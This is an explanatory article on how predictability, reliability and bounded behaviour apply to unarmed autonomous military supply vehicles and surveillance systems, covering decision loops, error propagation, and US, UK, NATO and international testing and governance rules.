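# Predictability and Bounded Behaviour in Autonomous Military Logistics and Situational-Awareness Systems

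## Which military systems are meant, and how do they sense, decide and act?

Autonomous logistics and situational-awareness systems are unarmed machines and software that armed forces use to move supplies or watch an area without a person controlling every step. Some are vehicles, such as a truck that drives its own route, a drone that carries water to a platoon, or an uncrewed boat that crosses between islands. Others produce information, such as a camera drone over a road junction or a program that merges reports from many sensors into one map. They appeal to commanders because driving a supply convoy or manning an observation post puts soldiers in danger. But with no driver or pilot in continuous control, people need to know beforehand what the machine will do, or at least what limits it will stay within, when its sensors are inaccurate and conditions change.

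### Systems that carry and systems that watch

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, names reconnaissance and supply chains among the intended uses and covers robotic and purely digital systems under separate headings. For resupply alone, the U.S. Army's *G-TEAD USARPAC ACE 27-01* (2026) invited companies to propose aircraft, ground vehicles, or surface vessels able to carry one to four twenty-foot containers.

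A current example on land is the Army's Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, which is converted from a "by-wire" version of a truck the Army already owns, the Palletized Load System. Its steering and brakes respond to electrical signals, so a computer can operate them. *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) reported that the program began with three competing companies, each building four prototypes. The Army has since picked one of them, Carnegie Robotics, and aims to give a unit prototypes by the middle of fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

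Cargo drones are further along. In March 2026 the Marine Corps launched and recovered the TRV-150C, a small resupply drone, several times over two weeks aboard an amphibious transport ship, according to the Department of War's *Marines Conduct Cargo UAS Shipboard Testing* (2026). The same month, the Army moved from prototypes to production when it awarded SURVICE Engineering a contract for an aerial delivery system, according to the U.S. Army's *PM UAS awards production contract for Joint Autonomous Aerial Resupply Systems* (2026).

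The Marines' autonomous low-profile vessel is a semi-submersible cargo boat modelled on those used by drug smugglers. After a regiment on Okinawa tested it, the Commandant announced that it would become a program of record, meaning an established acquisition program. Military Times' *Pacific Marines will be first to test-drive new pilot-optional helicopter* (2026) covers the boat and a much larger project, a cargo helicopter that the Marines want to demonstrate in the Pacific in 2027. In that article, the officer in charge of the concept said that the demonstration aircraft would very likely not be completely autonomous, and that the Marines wanted versions a pilot could still fly. The truck program has a similar plan. Slides from NDIA (2024), the American defence-industry association, show an incremental approach with full autonomy as the long-term aim. The word "autonomous" in a program's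 name therefore often describes its long-term goal.

Systems that watch and report get less publicity. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) includes tethered surveillance drones and sensor posts that send automated alerts. Other software merges reports from several sensors. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Decisive Shift*, a manager at the sensor company Teledyne FLIR gives the example of mine clearing, where various sensors look for hazards between two points and the combined result marks areas of high and low risk. This is a vendor's description of what customers want, and it includes no performance measurements.

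### Automation, autonomy, artificial intelligence

People use the terms automation, autonomy, artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning loosely, but the differences affect what a tester has to examine. Automation is a fixed response to a condition that the designer foresaw, as when cruise control opens the throttle because speed has fallen below the setting. Autonomy begins when people delegate a whole task to a machine and let it choose among actions along the way. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines autonomy by this delegation and treats AI as one means of carrying out the task. It defines AI as the ability of machines to do things that normally require human intelligence. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a program derives its behaviour from data rather than from explicitly written rules.

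The guidebook's example is a ground vehicle that collects or delivers cargo. One component uses machine learning to pick out objects in the camera video. Another plans the route from road databases and live traffic reports, and may use only hand-written rules. A third combines the results and determines braking, steering and signalling. The vehicle would still count as autonomous if none of its components used machine learning.

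Hand-written components can also make a system unpredictable. The Department of Defense cautions that components can interact in unpredictable ways, either because one of them is a learned "black box" whose inputs and outputs nobody can fully map, or because a conventional algorithm optimises for an undocumented criterion deep in its code.

Most of the systems above are best described as semi-autonomous, meaning they carry out some tasks without continuous human control while a person sets the goals, supervises or can intervene. American Rheinmetall, for example, is building four supply vehicles for the Army. Soldiers will set their goals with spoken commands in ordinary language, and software will do the driving, according to Truck News' *American Rheinmetall taps Harbinger platform for Army autonomous logistics vehicles*. The degree of human involvement can also change during a single trip.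 In the guidebook's example, the cargo vehicle drives itself on clear roads, but when it detects a construction crew it pulls over and signals a remote operator, who steers it through the single open lane before the software takes over again. The guidebook describes a human as "in the loop" if they must approve each decision, "on the loop" if they watch and step in when something goes wrong, and "out of the loop" if the system runs with no oversight.

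American weapons policy gives "semi-autonomous" a narrower meaning. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies the term to weapon systems intended to engage only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This definition depends only on who selects the targets, and a supply truck has none, so the directive's term does not describe how much of the driving a person does.

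### One turn of the decision loop

All these machines repeatedly sense their surroundings, interpret the readings, choose an action, carry it out and sense the result. The guidebook calls this decision loop observe-orient-decide-act, after a model of how people make decisions in combat.

For example, an unarmed resupply truck 2.5 m wide might drive at 10 m/s (36 km/h) along a corridor 6 m wide, such as a lane that engineers have cleared of mines or a track between two ditches. When centred, the truck has (6 − 2.5) / 2 = 1.75 m to spare on each side.

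The *state* of the truck is the set of quantities that, together with its steering commands and outside forces, determine where it goes next. The main ones are its sideways offset from the centre line, its heading and its speed. At this speed, a truck whose heading is two degrees off the corridor's direction drifts sideways by about 0.35 m every second and, if nothing corrects it, drifts the full 1.75 m in five seconds.

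To follow one turn of the loop it helps to simplify and look at the offset alone. Suppose the truck is 0.40 m to the right of the centre line. Its sensors put it at 0.50 m. The extra 0.10 m is *sensor noise*, an error in the measurement, which may be random, constant or slowly drifting. The *controller*, the part of the software that turns the estimated state into a command, follows a simple rule: remove half of the measured offset on each turn. It therefore steers the truck 0.25 m to the left. Meanwhile a rut shoves the wheels 0.05 m to the right. The rut is a *disturbance*, an outside influence on the truck itself, and it would move the truck just as far if the sensors were perfect. The truck ends the turn 0.20 m right of centre. In general:

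new offset = old offset − ½ × (old offset + sensor noise) + disturbance

Multiplied out, this becomes:

new offset = ½ × old offset − ½ × sensor noise + disturbance

The first term on the right shows the benefit of *feedback*. Because the truck measures the result of its last action before it takes the next one, each action halves the existing error, whatever caused it. The second term shows the drawback, which is that half of each measurement error becomes actual sideways movement.

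The formula assumes that the controller acts on a fresh measurement, but in practice there is always some *delay*, because processing a camera image and turning the wheels of a loaded truck take time. With a total delay of 0.2 s, the truck rolls another 2 m before the correction takes effect. Delay can also make the truck overshoot, because the controller is still correcting an error that has already gone. For example, if each correction uses a measurement from one turn earlier, and there is no noise or disturbance, a truck that starts with a steady offset of 0.40 m to the right will be 0.20 m to the right on the next turn, then at zero, then 0.10 m to the left.

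A real truck is harder to control than this because it cannot slide sideways. It has to change its heading first, and its offset then changes as it moves. Real loops also have many more parts. The Department of Defense points out that noise, delay or poor calibration in one stage can escalate through the others, and that teams who test each component with ideal inputs risk overestimating what the assembled system can do.

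### Where the errors go

Suppose the truck's position sensor always reads half a metre too far to the right. The controller steers left until the reading is zero, which leaves the truck half a metre left of the centre line, with 1.25 m to spare on the left and 2.25 m on the right. Later readings also place the truck on the centre line, so the controller cannot detect the mistake unless the truck has a second, independent way to find its position. A gust of wind that pushed the truck half a metre sideways would do less lasting harm, because the sensors would register the shift and the controller would correct it.

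If a program that merges sensor reports makes the same half-metre error, it plots a parked vehicle half a metre from its true position. The program doesn't move anything, so the error doesn't affect what its sensors measure next, but it does reach whoever is reading the map. Half a metre will probably not matter to that person. A collapsed bridge shown as intact matters a great deal, and the harm then depends on whether the reader doubts the report and has time to check it. For this reason, when a person is part of the loop, the Department of Defense also tests the quality and delay of the display and the operator's training and experience. The department leaves decision aids that do not physically act out of the guidebook's scope, so much of its advice applies to the truck but not to the mapping program.

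In practice, the division is less clear. A surveillance drone belongs on both sides because it has to hold its position in the wind while sending pictures to someone else. Merging software usually builds each new picture partly on the previous one, so a mistake can persist inside the program even though the program never acts on the outside world. If a headquarters connects the map directly to the truck's route planner, with nobody reading the map in between, the two systems form one loop and the map's errors pass to the truck.

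### The conditions a system is built for

The amount of noise, disturbance and delay depends on where the system operates. Engineers therefore specify an *operational design domain*, meaning the terrain, weather, traffic, communications and threats for which they designed the system and to which their evidence applies.

The Army is testing commercial self-driving vehicles in a deliberately small domain at Fort Benning, Georgia, as replacements for the ordinary cars and vans that move people and supplies around a base. According to *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026), human drivers first map pre-approved routes, which exclude the airfield, the ammunition points and the tactical compounds. The vehicles then drive themselves with a safety driver aboard, and the Army intends to run them empty only after this stage. The use is military in that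 the Army owns the road, but the conditions are otherwise close to those of a civilian robotaxi.

The U.S. Army is also moving commercial driving software onto infantry vehicles. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* reports that it hired three companies to do this and that soldiers are due to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026. Away from the base, the software may have no lane markings or current map to rely on, and other drivers may not follow traffic law. The guidebook's list of military conditions includes electromagnetic interference and adversaries who try to disrupt the system. Civilian developers seldom have to plan for deliberate jamming of satellite signals.

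The right response to a problem also changes. The guidebook's cargo vehicle pulls over and calls a remote operator, which is sensible on a public road but requires a working radio link and a safe place to stop. A supply route under observation may have neither.

Military operating conditions also vary. In November 2026 soldiers in Hawaii tested resupply robots from six companies, and evaluators found that some lacked mobility and some carried their weight too high to stay stable. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* gives no failure rates, but it reports an Army official's view that a robot which struggles in the Hawaiian jungle could still be useful in Europe. Another officer noted that Arctic cold makes it hard to keep batteries performing. *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Army plans to try supply robots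 for Arctic use at Camp Ripley, Minnesota.

The truck in its 6 m corridor also needs a domain. Its width and speed fix the 1.75 m margin, but how much of it the truck uses depends on the surface, load, light and quality of the position signal. An engineer would learn little from test runs on dry gravel in daylight about how the truck would behave in the same corridor in mud at night.

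## What does it mean for such a system to be predictable?

A system is predictable to the extent that people can say in advance what it will do in given circumstances, or what limits its behaviour will stay within. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which people can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" The definition covers wrong outcomes as well as right ones, so a truck that drives into the ditch at the same bend every morning is highly predictable.

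### Performance, actions and effects

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Arthur Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical predictability, operational predictability and predictability of effects.

*Technical predictability* is the degree to which a system performs in use as it did in testing. Suppose a truck's camera software found 98 of every 100 fallen branches on a dry test track. It is technically predictable if it also finds about 98 of every 100 in a wet forest, but not if it finds only 70. UNIDIR's summary of a later study, *Known Unknowns* (2021), gives a reason to expect such a drop. Autonomous systems need data that resemble the data their developers used, and such data are hard to collect in war. UNIDIR concludes that some failures of these systems will be inevitable yet impossible to anticipate.

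*Operational predictability* is how well people can anticipate a system's individual actions. Suppose a commander orders the truck to reach a depot by dawn and lets it choose among three tracks because nobody knows what state they are in. Even if the software works exactly as it did in testing, the commander won't know which track the truck will take, since the choice depends on the mud and fallen trees it meets.

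*Predictability of effects* is how far people can anticipate the consequences of a system's actions. A cargo drone might fly the planned route and set its load down on the right spot, but its noise might give away the position of the platoon it is supplying. To foresee this, the planner needs to know who is listening nearby, which can't be learned from testing the drone alone.

Several machines together can also behave in ways that none of them would alone. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, warn that hidden interactions between autonomous systems can create feedback loops and unintended risks. For example, two trucks that each give way to oncoming traffic might meet at a narrow bridge and both wait indefinitely.

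### How often a system fails, and how

Predictability is different from reliability. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. The ICRC submitted the paper (CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7) in August 2019 to the government experts who discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Although the paper is about weapons, it draws on experience with civilian robots, and the distinction applies equally well to a supply truck.

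One autonomous truck might fail on 5 runs in 100, always by stopping when dust blinds its sensors. Another might fail on only 1 run in 100, but nobody can foresee whether it will stop, take a wrong turning or leave the road. The first truck is less reliable but more predictable, at least to someone who can forecast dust.

For simplicity, we assume that truck A stops on every dusty run and that both figures are long-run rates. A commander with a good forecast can keep truck A at the depot on dusty days and send a truck with a driver instead. Truck A doesn't fail on the other days. The commander can also work out that truck A would fail on half its runs on a plain where dust blows on half of all days. Nobody knows what causes truck B's failures, so nobody can do this calculation for it, and its rate of 1 in 100 may not hold on the plain.

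A commander would prefer truck A where dust is rare or easy to forecast, other transport is available, and a surprise would be dangerous, such as on a lane through a minefield or a road shared with civilians. Truck B is the better choice where dust is common, the load is urgent, and a stray truck would do little damage.

The consequences of each failure also matter. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, notes that people often quantify risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. If recovering a stopped truck takes one hour, truck A needs five hours of work per 100 runs. Truck B needs less if its failures take less than five hours to fix on average. But the commander has little basis for estimating that average, because the next failure may be unlike any earlier one.

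The comparison changes again when trucks travel in convoys. Ten copies of truck A meet the same dust, so all ten arrive on 95 days in 100 and none arrive on the other five. If truck B's failures are independent of each other, all ten copies arrive on only about 90 days in 100, but at least nine arrive on more than 99. A unit that can do without one load but not all ten should choose truck B.

Wallach argues that people need a definition of predictability only because traditional engineering standards of reliability no longer suffice for increasingly autonomous machines. One reason is that each corrected error or added feature can change a system's behaviour in ways that only another round of extensive testing would reveal, so a good reliability record may describe an earlier version of the software. The problem is harder for systems that continue to learn after delivery, because they keep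 changing after testing ends.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the limits of averages with six imaginary self-driving cars that all score 62.5% on average. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is. Two more depend on both, and the last two follow no simple pattern. A planner could keep the fog-sensitive car at home on foggy days, but would have no such rule for the last two. The paper concludes that, other things being equal, people should prefer the more predictable system, which is hard to dispute. It also argues that predictability should take priority over performance. The example of the two trucks suggests that this is too strong as a general rule, because on the dusty plain truck A's failures would be easy to foresee but half the supplies would still not arrive.

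### Three strengths of claim

People who call a truck predictable may be claiming to know its exact next action, the distribution of its possible outcomes, or only a set that will contain its outcomes. The truck in the 6 m corridor shows the difference. If it starts 0.40 m right of centre, its offset after one turn of the decision loop will be 0.20 m, minus half the sensor noise, plus the push from any rut.

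To predict the *exact action*, someone would have to know the noise and the rut beforehand. In the field nobody has this information.

To predict the *distribution of outcomes*, people need to know how often each error occurs. Suppose the noise is never more than 0.10 m in either direction and the push from a rut is never more than 0.05 m. Suppose also that all values within those ranges are equally likely and the two errors are independent. The truck will then end the turn between 0.15 m and 0.25 m right of centre three times out of four.

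People need only the ranges to predict a *known set*. They can say that the truck will end the turn between 0.10 m and 0.30 m right of centre without knowing which values are likely.

A distribution helps a planner decide how many trucks to send, while a known set helps an engineer decide how wide a lane to clear. A distribution is a poor guide to rare disasters, because testers may never have observed one. A known set rules out everything outside it, but only while its assumptions hold. If an opponent jams the position signal and the noise grows to 2 m, the truck may end up well outside the range. A set can also be too wide to be useful, for example if a supplier guarantees only that the truck will stay on the island.

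Trucks A and B differ in the same way. People know how often each truck fails, but they know every possible outcome only for truck A, which either arrives or stops in dust. The commander of truck B faces what Spazian and colleagues call the "known unknowns" paradox. Since all autonomous systems fail, people have grounds to anticipate harm even when they don't know when or how it will happen. The commander can expect about one failure in 100 runs but can do little to prepare for it.

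Wallach holds that only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable, and that everything else is predictable to a degree. A few of a system's limits rest on physics. For example, a truck with fuel for 80 km cannot drive 100 km. Most limits depend on working sensors, software and brakes, so people cannot be completely confident in them. According to the University of York's *Pyramid of Predictability*, regulators once aimed for systems that engineers had verified under all conditions, found this unachievable as software grew more complex, and now try to set a threshold of acceptable risk.

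### Is a predictable overall result enough?

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, JSP 936, describes an autonomous system as one whose overall activity may be predictable although its individual actions may not be. This is part of a definition rather than a rule, but the ministry explains "reliable" in a similar way. Outputs need not be entirely predictable, as long as the behaviour achieves the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria. British policy therefore accepts unpredictable individual actions if the overall result is acceptable.

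For many tasks, it is enough that a system's overall results are predictable. A platoon waiting for water does not care whether the drone passes to the left or the right of a hill. But overall predictability is not enough when a single action can do serious, irreversible harm. Suppose each truck in a fleet picks its own route, and the fleet delivers 98% of its loads on time, week after week. The fleet's overall activity is very predictable. If one truck then takes a shortcut over a bridge that cannot bear its weight, the weekly figure hardly changes, even if people were standing under the bridge. Similarly, a mapping program that labels 99% of bridges correctly may have marked the one collapsed bridge as intact.

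"Overall" is also vague about the number of runs and the length of time. A logistics headquarters that handles 100 loads a week can plan around two late ones, but a fleet-wide average is little help to a platoon waiting for a single load.

The ministry considers overall results, but it also requires measures that limit where or when a system can act, or what it can do. Planners could use such a limit to rule out the weak bridge and still let the trucks choose among the other routes.

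### Who has to make the prediction?

Spazian and colleagues stress that predictability depends partly on the environment and partly on how well the people involved can understand the system, so it is not a fixed quality that everyone can measure in the same way.

A truck's designers know its code but may never have seen the road it will drive on. Its testers know how it behaved on the runs they watched. The operator knows the ground and the weather, but probably has only a short training course to go on when the truck does something odd. Troops walking beside the truck may know nothing about it, but they only need to predict whether it might swerve, reverse or start without warning. If it detects people dependably and never exceeds walking pace within 20 m of them, they can keep out of its way without knowing which track it will take next. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise expects explanations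 to suit each group's needs, and it counts civilians and allied forces among the groups that may need them.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes a way to measure how predictability depends on who is predicting. Before each run, a forecaster states the probability that the truck will fail. The forecaster's score is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The system's unpredictability is the lowest average score that any forecaster with given information and resources can achieve.

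For a forecaster with no information about dust, the best forecast for truck A is 5% on every run, which gives an average score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The best forecast for truck B is 1%, which gives 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so truck B is more predictable to this forecaster. A forecaster who knows exactly when dust will blow scores zero on truck A but still 0.0099 on truck B. An army could therefore make truck A more predictable by giving its operators a better dust forecast, without changing the truck.

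This version of the score records only whether a run fails. It omits that truck A's failures are all alike while truck B's vary, which may be what a commander most wants to know.

### Predicting without knowing the reasons

Experts disagree about whether people need to understand a system's reasons to predict what it will do. Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons policy, argued in a podcast that people cannot predict a system they do not sufficiently understand. Holland Michel argues that AI should both do what people expect and do it for intelligible reasons. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision, but considers that people can still judge the overall risk from tests of its performance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests training a separate model to forecast where a system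 will succeed, without modelling the system's inner workings.

The ICRC uses "predictability" in a narrow sense, to mean knowledge of the process by which a system works, and in a broad sense, to mean knowledge of the outcome. People can have one without the other. Anyone can learn the corridor truck's steering rule in a minute, but they can't say exactly where the truck will be an hour later, because they don't know the ruts. A soldier who has followed the same truck for a month may know that it always hesitates at puddles without knowing why.

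A record of a system's past performance is enough to predict its behaviour only in conditions similar to those in the record. Knowing why the system behaves as it does matters most when conditions change. Suppose engineers find that an autonomous truck stops in dust because its software mistakes laser reflections from airborne particles for a solid obstacle. They can then predict that it will probably also stop in smoke and heavy snow, even if nobody has tested it there. If they had only a record of its stops in dust, they would have to test each new condition separately.

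Explaining a failure afterwards is less useful than anticipating it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and argues that the key question is whether people could have anticipated the failure. It also cautions that language models can imitate human explanations without giving the actual explanation. A language model aboard a truck might produce a fluent explanation for a turn without helping the operator predict the truck's later turns.

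### Adaptability and the opponent

One serious argument against demanding much predictability is that armies want autonomy for situations nobody foresaw. NATO defines autonomy as the ability to respond to uncertain situations by independently composing and selecting courses of action, a definition the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces. If engineers could list every action in advance, they could write a fixed script instead. A truck that may do only what its planners foresaw will get stuck when it meets an obstacle they missed.

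Opponents also benefit from regular behaviour. Someone who learns that truck A stops in dust can stop it with a smoke grenade. If a truck always brakes for people, one person standing in the road can halt a convoy. A convoy that leaves at the same hour every night by the same road is easy to ambush.

People can fix the limits on a system's behaviour and let its actions vary inside them. The ICRC makes the general point that limiting an autonomous system's task, environment, duration and area can make the consequences of using it more predictable. Suppose engineers clear three separate routes, and each night the software randomly picks one of them and one of three one-hour slots between 0100 and 0400. Friendly troops know which routes to keep off and when. An opponent who can watch only one route for one hour has a one-in-nine chance of meeting the convoy.

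The random choice is essential because adaptability alone does not make a convoy hard to ambush. Software that always picks the fastest route adapts to conditions, but an opponent with a similar map and weather report can often work out the same route.

The reply is weaker for the limits themselves, because an opponent can exploit some of the behaviour that friendly troops most need to predict. A truck in a cleared lane should probably stop when it loses its position signal, so an opponent with a jammer could stop it on any of the three routes. Designers could let it continue slowly for a short distance, estimating its position by counting wheel turns. This would make jamming less effective, but the position error would grow as the truck moved. Other rules leave even less room for variation. Friendly troops rely on the truck to brake for people every time, so designers cannot make that behaviour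 random to confuse an enemy.

Limits also make the system less adaptable. If a flood destroys a bridge that all three routes cross, a truck that must stay on those routes cannot deliver, even if there is a shallow ford 500 m upstream. A commander with a working radio link can widen the limits, but will then know less about where the truck will be. How far to widen them depends on what lies outside them. A truck crossing empty desert can have several kilometres to choose from, while one in a mined area has only the width of the cleared lane.

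## What do defence rules require?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which contains the main American rules for testing autonomous machines, applies only to weapon systems. The department's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems merely recommends the directive's principles as good practice for everything else. A team building an autonomous supply truck can therefore disregard the directive without breaking a rule.

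The team still has to test the truck, because a separate order, Instruction 5000.89, covers everything the department acquires. It requires developmental testing, which helps engineers find and fix problems while they build a system, and operational testing, which shows how the system performs in realistic use. Testers must start work while others are still writing the requirements, to check that the key ones are measurable, testable and achievable. The guidebook acknowledges that testers have often had little part in this stage. The directive adds requirements specific to autonomy, but these do not apply to unarmed systems.

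### What developers of autonomous weapons must do

The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive relies on reviews and tests instead. Three of the department's most senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before troops receive it.

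Developers must verify that the hardware and software meet their written requirements and validate that they meet users' needs. They must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behaviour", meaning behaviour that arises from interactions and that nobody designed, like the standoff between two trucks at a narrow bridge. This requirement is difficult because nobody can list what they have failed to anticipate. Testers can run thousands of simulated encounters and look for outcomes that no designer intended, but they can't rule out such outcomes this way.

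The rules on retesting are more concrete. After the first operational tests, developers must check that each later change has not weakened a critical safety feature, and must identify any new operating state, or mode. Suppose the same rule applied to a supply truck with four modes (driving, waiting, stopped and under remote control), and engineers added a fifth, in which the truck creeps forward by counting wheel turns after it loses its position signal. The department's director of operational testing could demand tests of the new mode. The director could also demand new operational tests of the whole truck, because the new mode alters the *state transition matrix*, the table of which modes can follow which. Four modes allow 4 × 3 = 12 switches between modes, and five allow 5 × 4 = 20. Some of the eight extra switches could be dangerous, such as a switch from remote control to creeping while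 the operator still believes that they are steering.

The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. On that principle, moving a truck from Georgia to Hawaii could require new tests even if its software had not changed.

### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials had 90 days, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No revision had been reported by early December, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

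Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that rapidly updating the existing directive could endanger American and allied troops. He credited the directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and let people stop them. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) listed six questions, including how the update would prevent friendly fire, and asked for answers by 26 June. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions, because some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

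This debate is about weapons. A new directive could satisfy all these critics and still leave supply trucks and camera drones outside its scope.

The recent instruction "Accelerated Mission Software" does apply to these systems. It took effect across the US defence department on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. If a coding tool rewrote an autonomous truck's braking routine, for example, a person would have to review and approve the new version. The instruction governs how people write the software but does not limit what the truck may do.

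### What the guidebook adds

For most questions about an unarmed system's behaviour, American testers have to rely on the guidebook, which assigns no duties to anyone. The Department of Defense wrote it mainly for government testers who work independently of the developer, and says it will keep updating the guidebook.

One of its main observations is that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A driver who reaches a flooded ford can turn back, but if the truck has no driver, someone has to anticipate floods months earlier and decide what the truck should do.

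According to the guidebook, developers' requirements for autonomous behaviour are also often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. Realistic data are scarce, and measures of how well people and machines work together are immature. The guidebook's recommendations include extensive simulation, tests in which people try to defeat the system, and *assurance cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. It also recommends *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler trusted function before the system breaches a limit. All of these measures are advisory, so a program short of time may leave any of them out.

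### What Britain requires

British policy applies to AI whether or not the system carries a weapon. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive of November 2024, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to apply as far as they can.

The team responsible for the truck in the 6 m cleared lane must define its operating context and explain it to the operators and to the people who answer for the risk. The context might specify daylight, dry ground, speeds up to 10 m/s and a position error of no more than 0.10 m. The ministry doesn't expect AI to be reliable outside its operating context, and accepts that AI will make some errors within it.

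The team must therefore also constrain the truck's behaviour. The limits can be on place, time or function. For example, the truck might have to stay in the lane, drive only between 0800 and 1600, and never reverse. The ministry's reason is that such limits make the risk easier to quantify. If the truck really cannot leave the lane, an analyst has to consider only the people and things that might be in it, instead of everything within driving range.

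Next, the team must set performance targets for that context and show that the system meets them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. JSP 936 gives no figures for either. One team might decide to show, with 80% confidence, that the truck fails on fewer than 1 run in 100. If the runs are independent, this takes about 160 runs without a failure. A more cautious team might aim for 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, which takes about 3,000 such runs. Both teams could claim to comply, depending on how serious they judged a failure to be.

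Where AI replaces people or older equipment, the team must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be enough to show that the new system is "globally at least equivalent", meaning at least as good overall. The ministry's example is route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned the routes. This gives the team a number to aim for, provided someone has recorded how often people fail. But even if the failure rate is equal, the new system's failures can stop a whole convoy at once, as dust does with truck A.

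The team must define and demonstrate how the system will respond to inputs that are outside its design but can reasonably be expected. In war, these include jamming. The ministry asks for careful thought about whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". For the truck, this is roughly the choice between stopping and continuing in a reduced way. The team must also analyse security threats, how components might fail, and the chance that a failure will spread through connected systems.

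These duties continue after delivery. Staff must monitor the truck's performance and its surroundings as often as the context requires. After an update, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones, since retraining can make software worse at things it used to do well. If the truck behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

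Some valuable precautions in JSP 936 are only recommendations. The team *should* explain how it will demonstrate that each requirement is met. When software advises an operator, the team *should* identify other sources of the same information. A mapping program might therefore comply even if its reader has no other way to check that a bridge is intact. JSP 936 is also inconsistent about whether teams must identify the operational design domain. Its passage on digital systems recommends doing so, while its later passages on AI in general make it compulsory.

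The *tailoring* clause in JSP 936 allows for uses of AI that cannot meet every requirement, even those marked "must". A team that departs from a requirement must assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry's cover note calls JSP 936 "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. However, if uncertainty about the evidence creates too much risk, the team must not adopt AI at all, though JSP 936 doesn't define that threshold.

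Risks that remain after safeguards need more senior approval the more serious they are. Individual organisations within the ministry can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to defence-wide committees, and the worst go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Even an unarmed supply truck might therefore need senior approval if it could hit pedestrians.

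### How far Britain has got

Each organisation within the UK Ministry of Defence has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, whose annual statement records how the organisation governs AI. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's summary of these statements, covers 17 organisations and describes the work as at "a formative stage". More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The biggest problem across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified people. The ministry acknowledged that it had not finished turning its general policy into instructions for particular uses.

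The senior officers do not develop, test or certify systems. Their statements can be evidence that an organisation has a process for managing risk, but not that a particular truck stays in its lane. The summary does not give the number of systems that met the requirements, failed them or used the tailoring clause.

Outsiders also have trouble judging how strictly the ministry applies its own rules. Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of AI ethics cards for defence teams. The ministry has since published more guidance for suppliers, which the law firm Burges Salmon reads as a sign that companies will need evidence about the whole system as well as scores for the AI model inside it. JSP 936 was still the main British framework in 2026, according to *AI in defence*, an article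 by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### International commitments

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers unarmed systems as well as weapons. The Department of Defense counted 58 endorsing states in 2025, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan, but not China, Russia or India. Endorsing states agree that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses and be rigorously tested throughout its life. They also agree that they should be able to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways and, if it keeps learning, should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. The United States has thus endorsed for all military AI much of what its own directive requires only for weapons. The declaration is not a treaty, and no outside body enforces it.

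NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, also include reliability and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its principles as closely aligned with NATO's. A NATO review board is working on a certification standard, which could give assessors more definite requirements to check.

The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence is therefore only advisory for member states.

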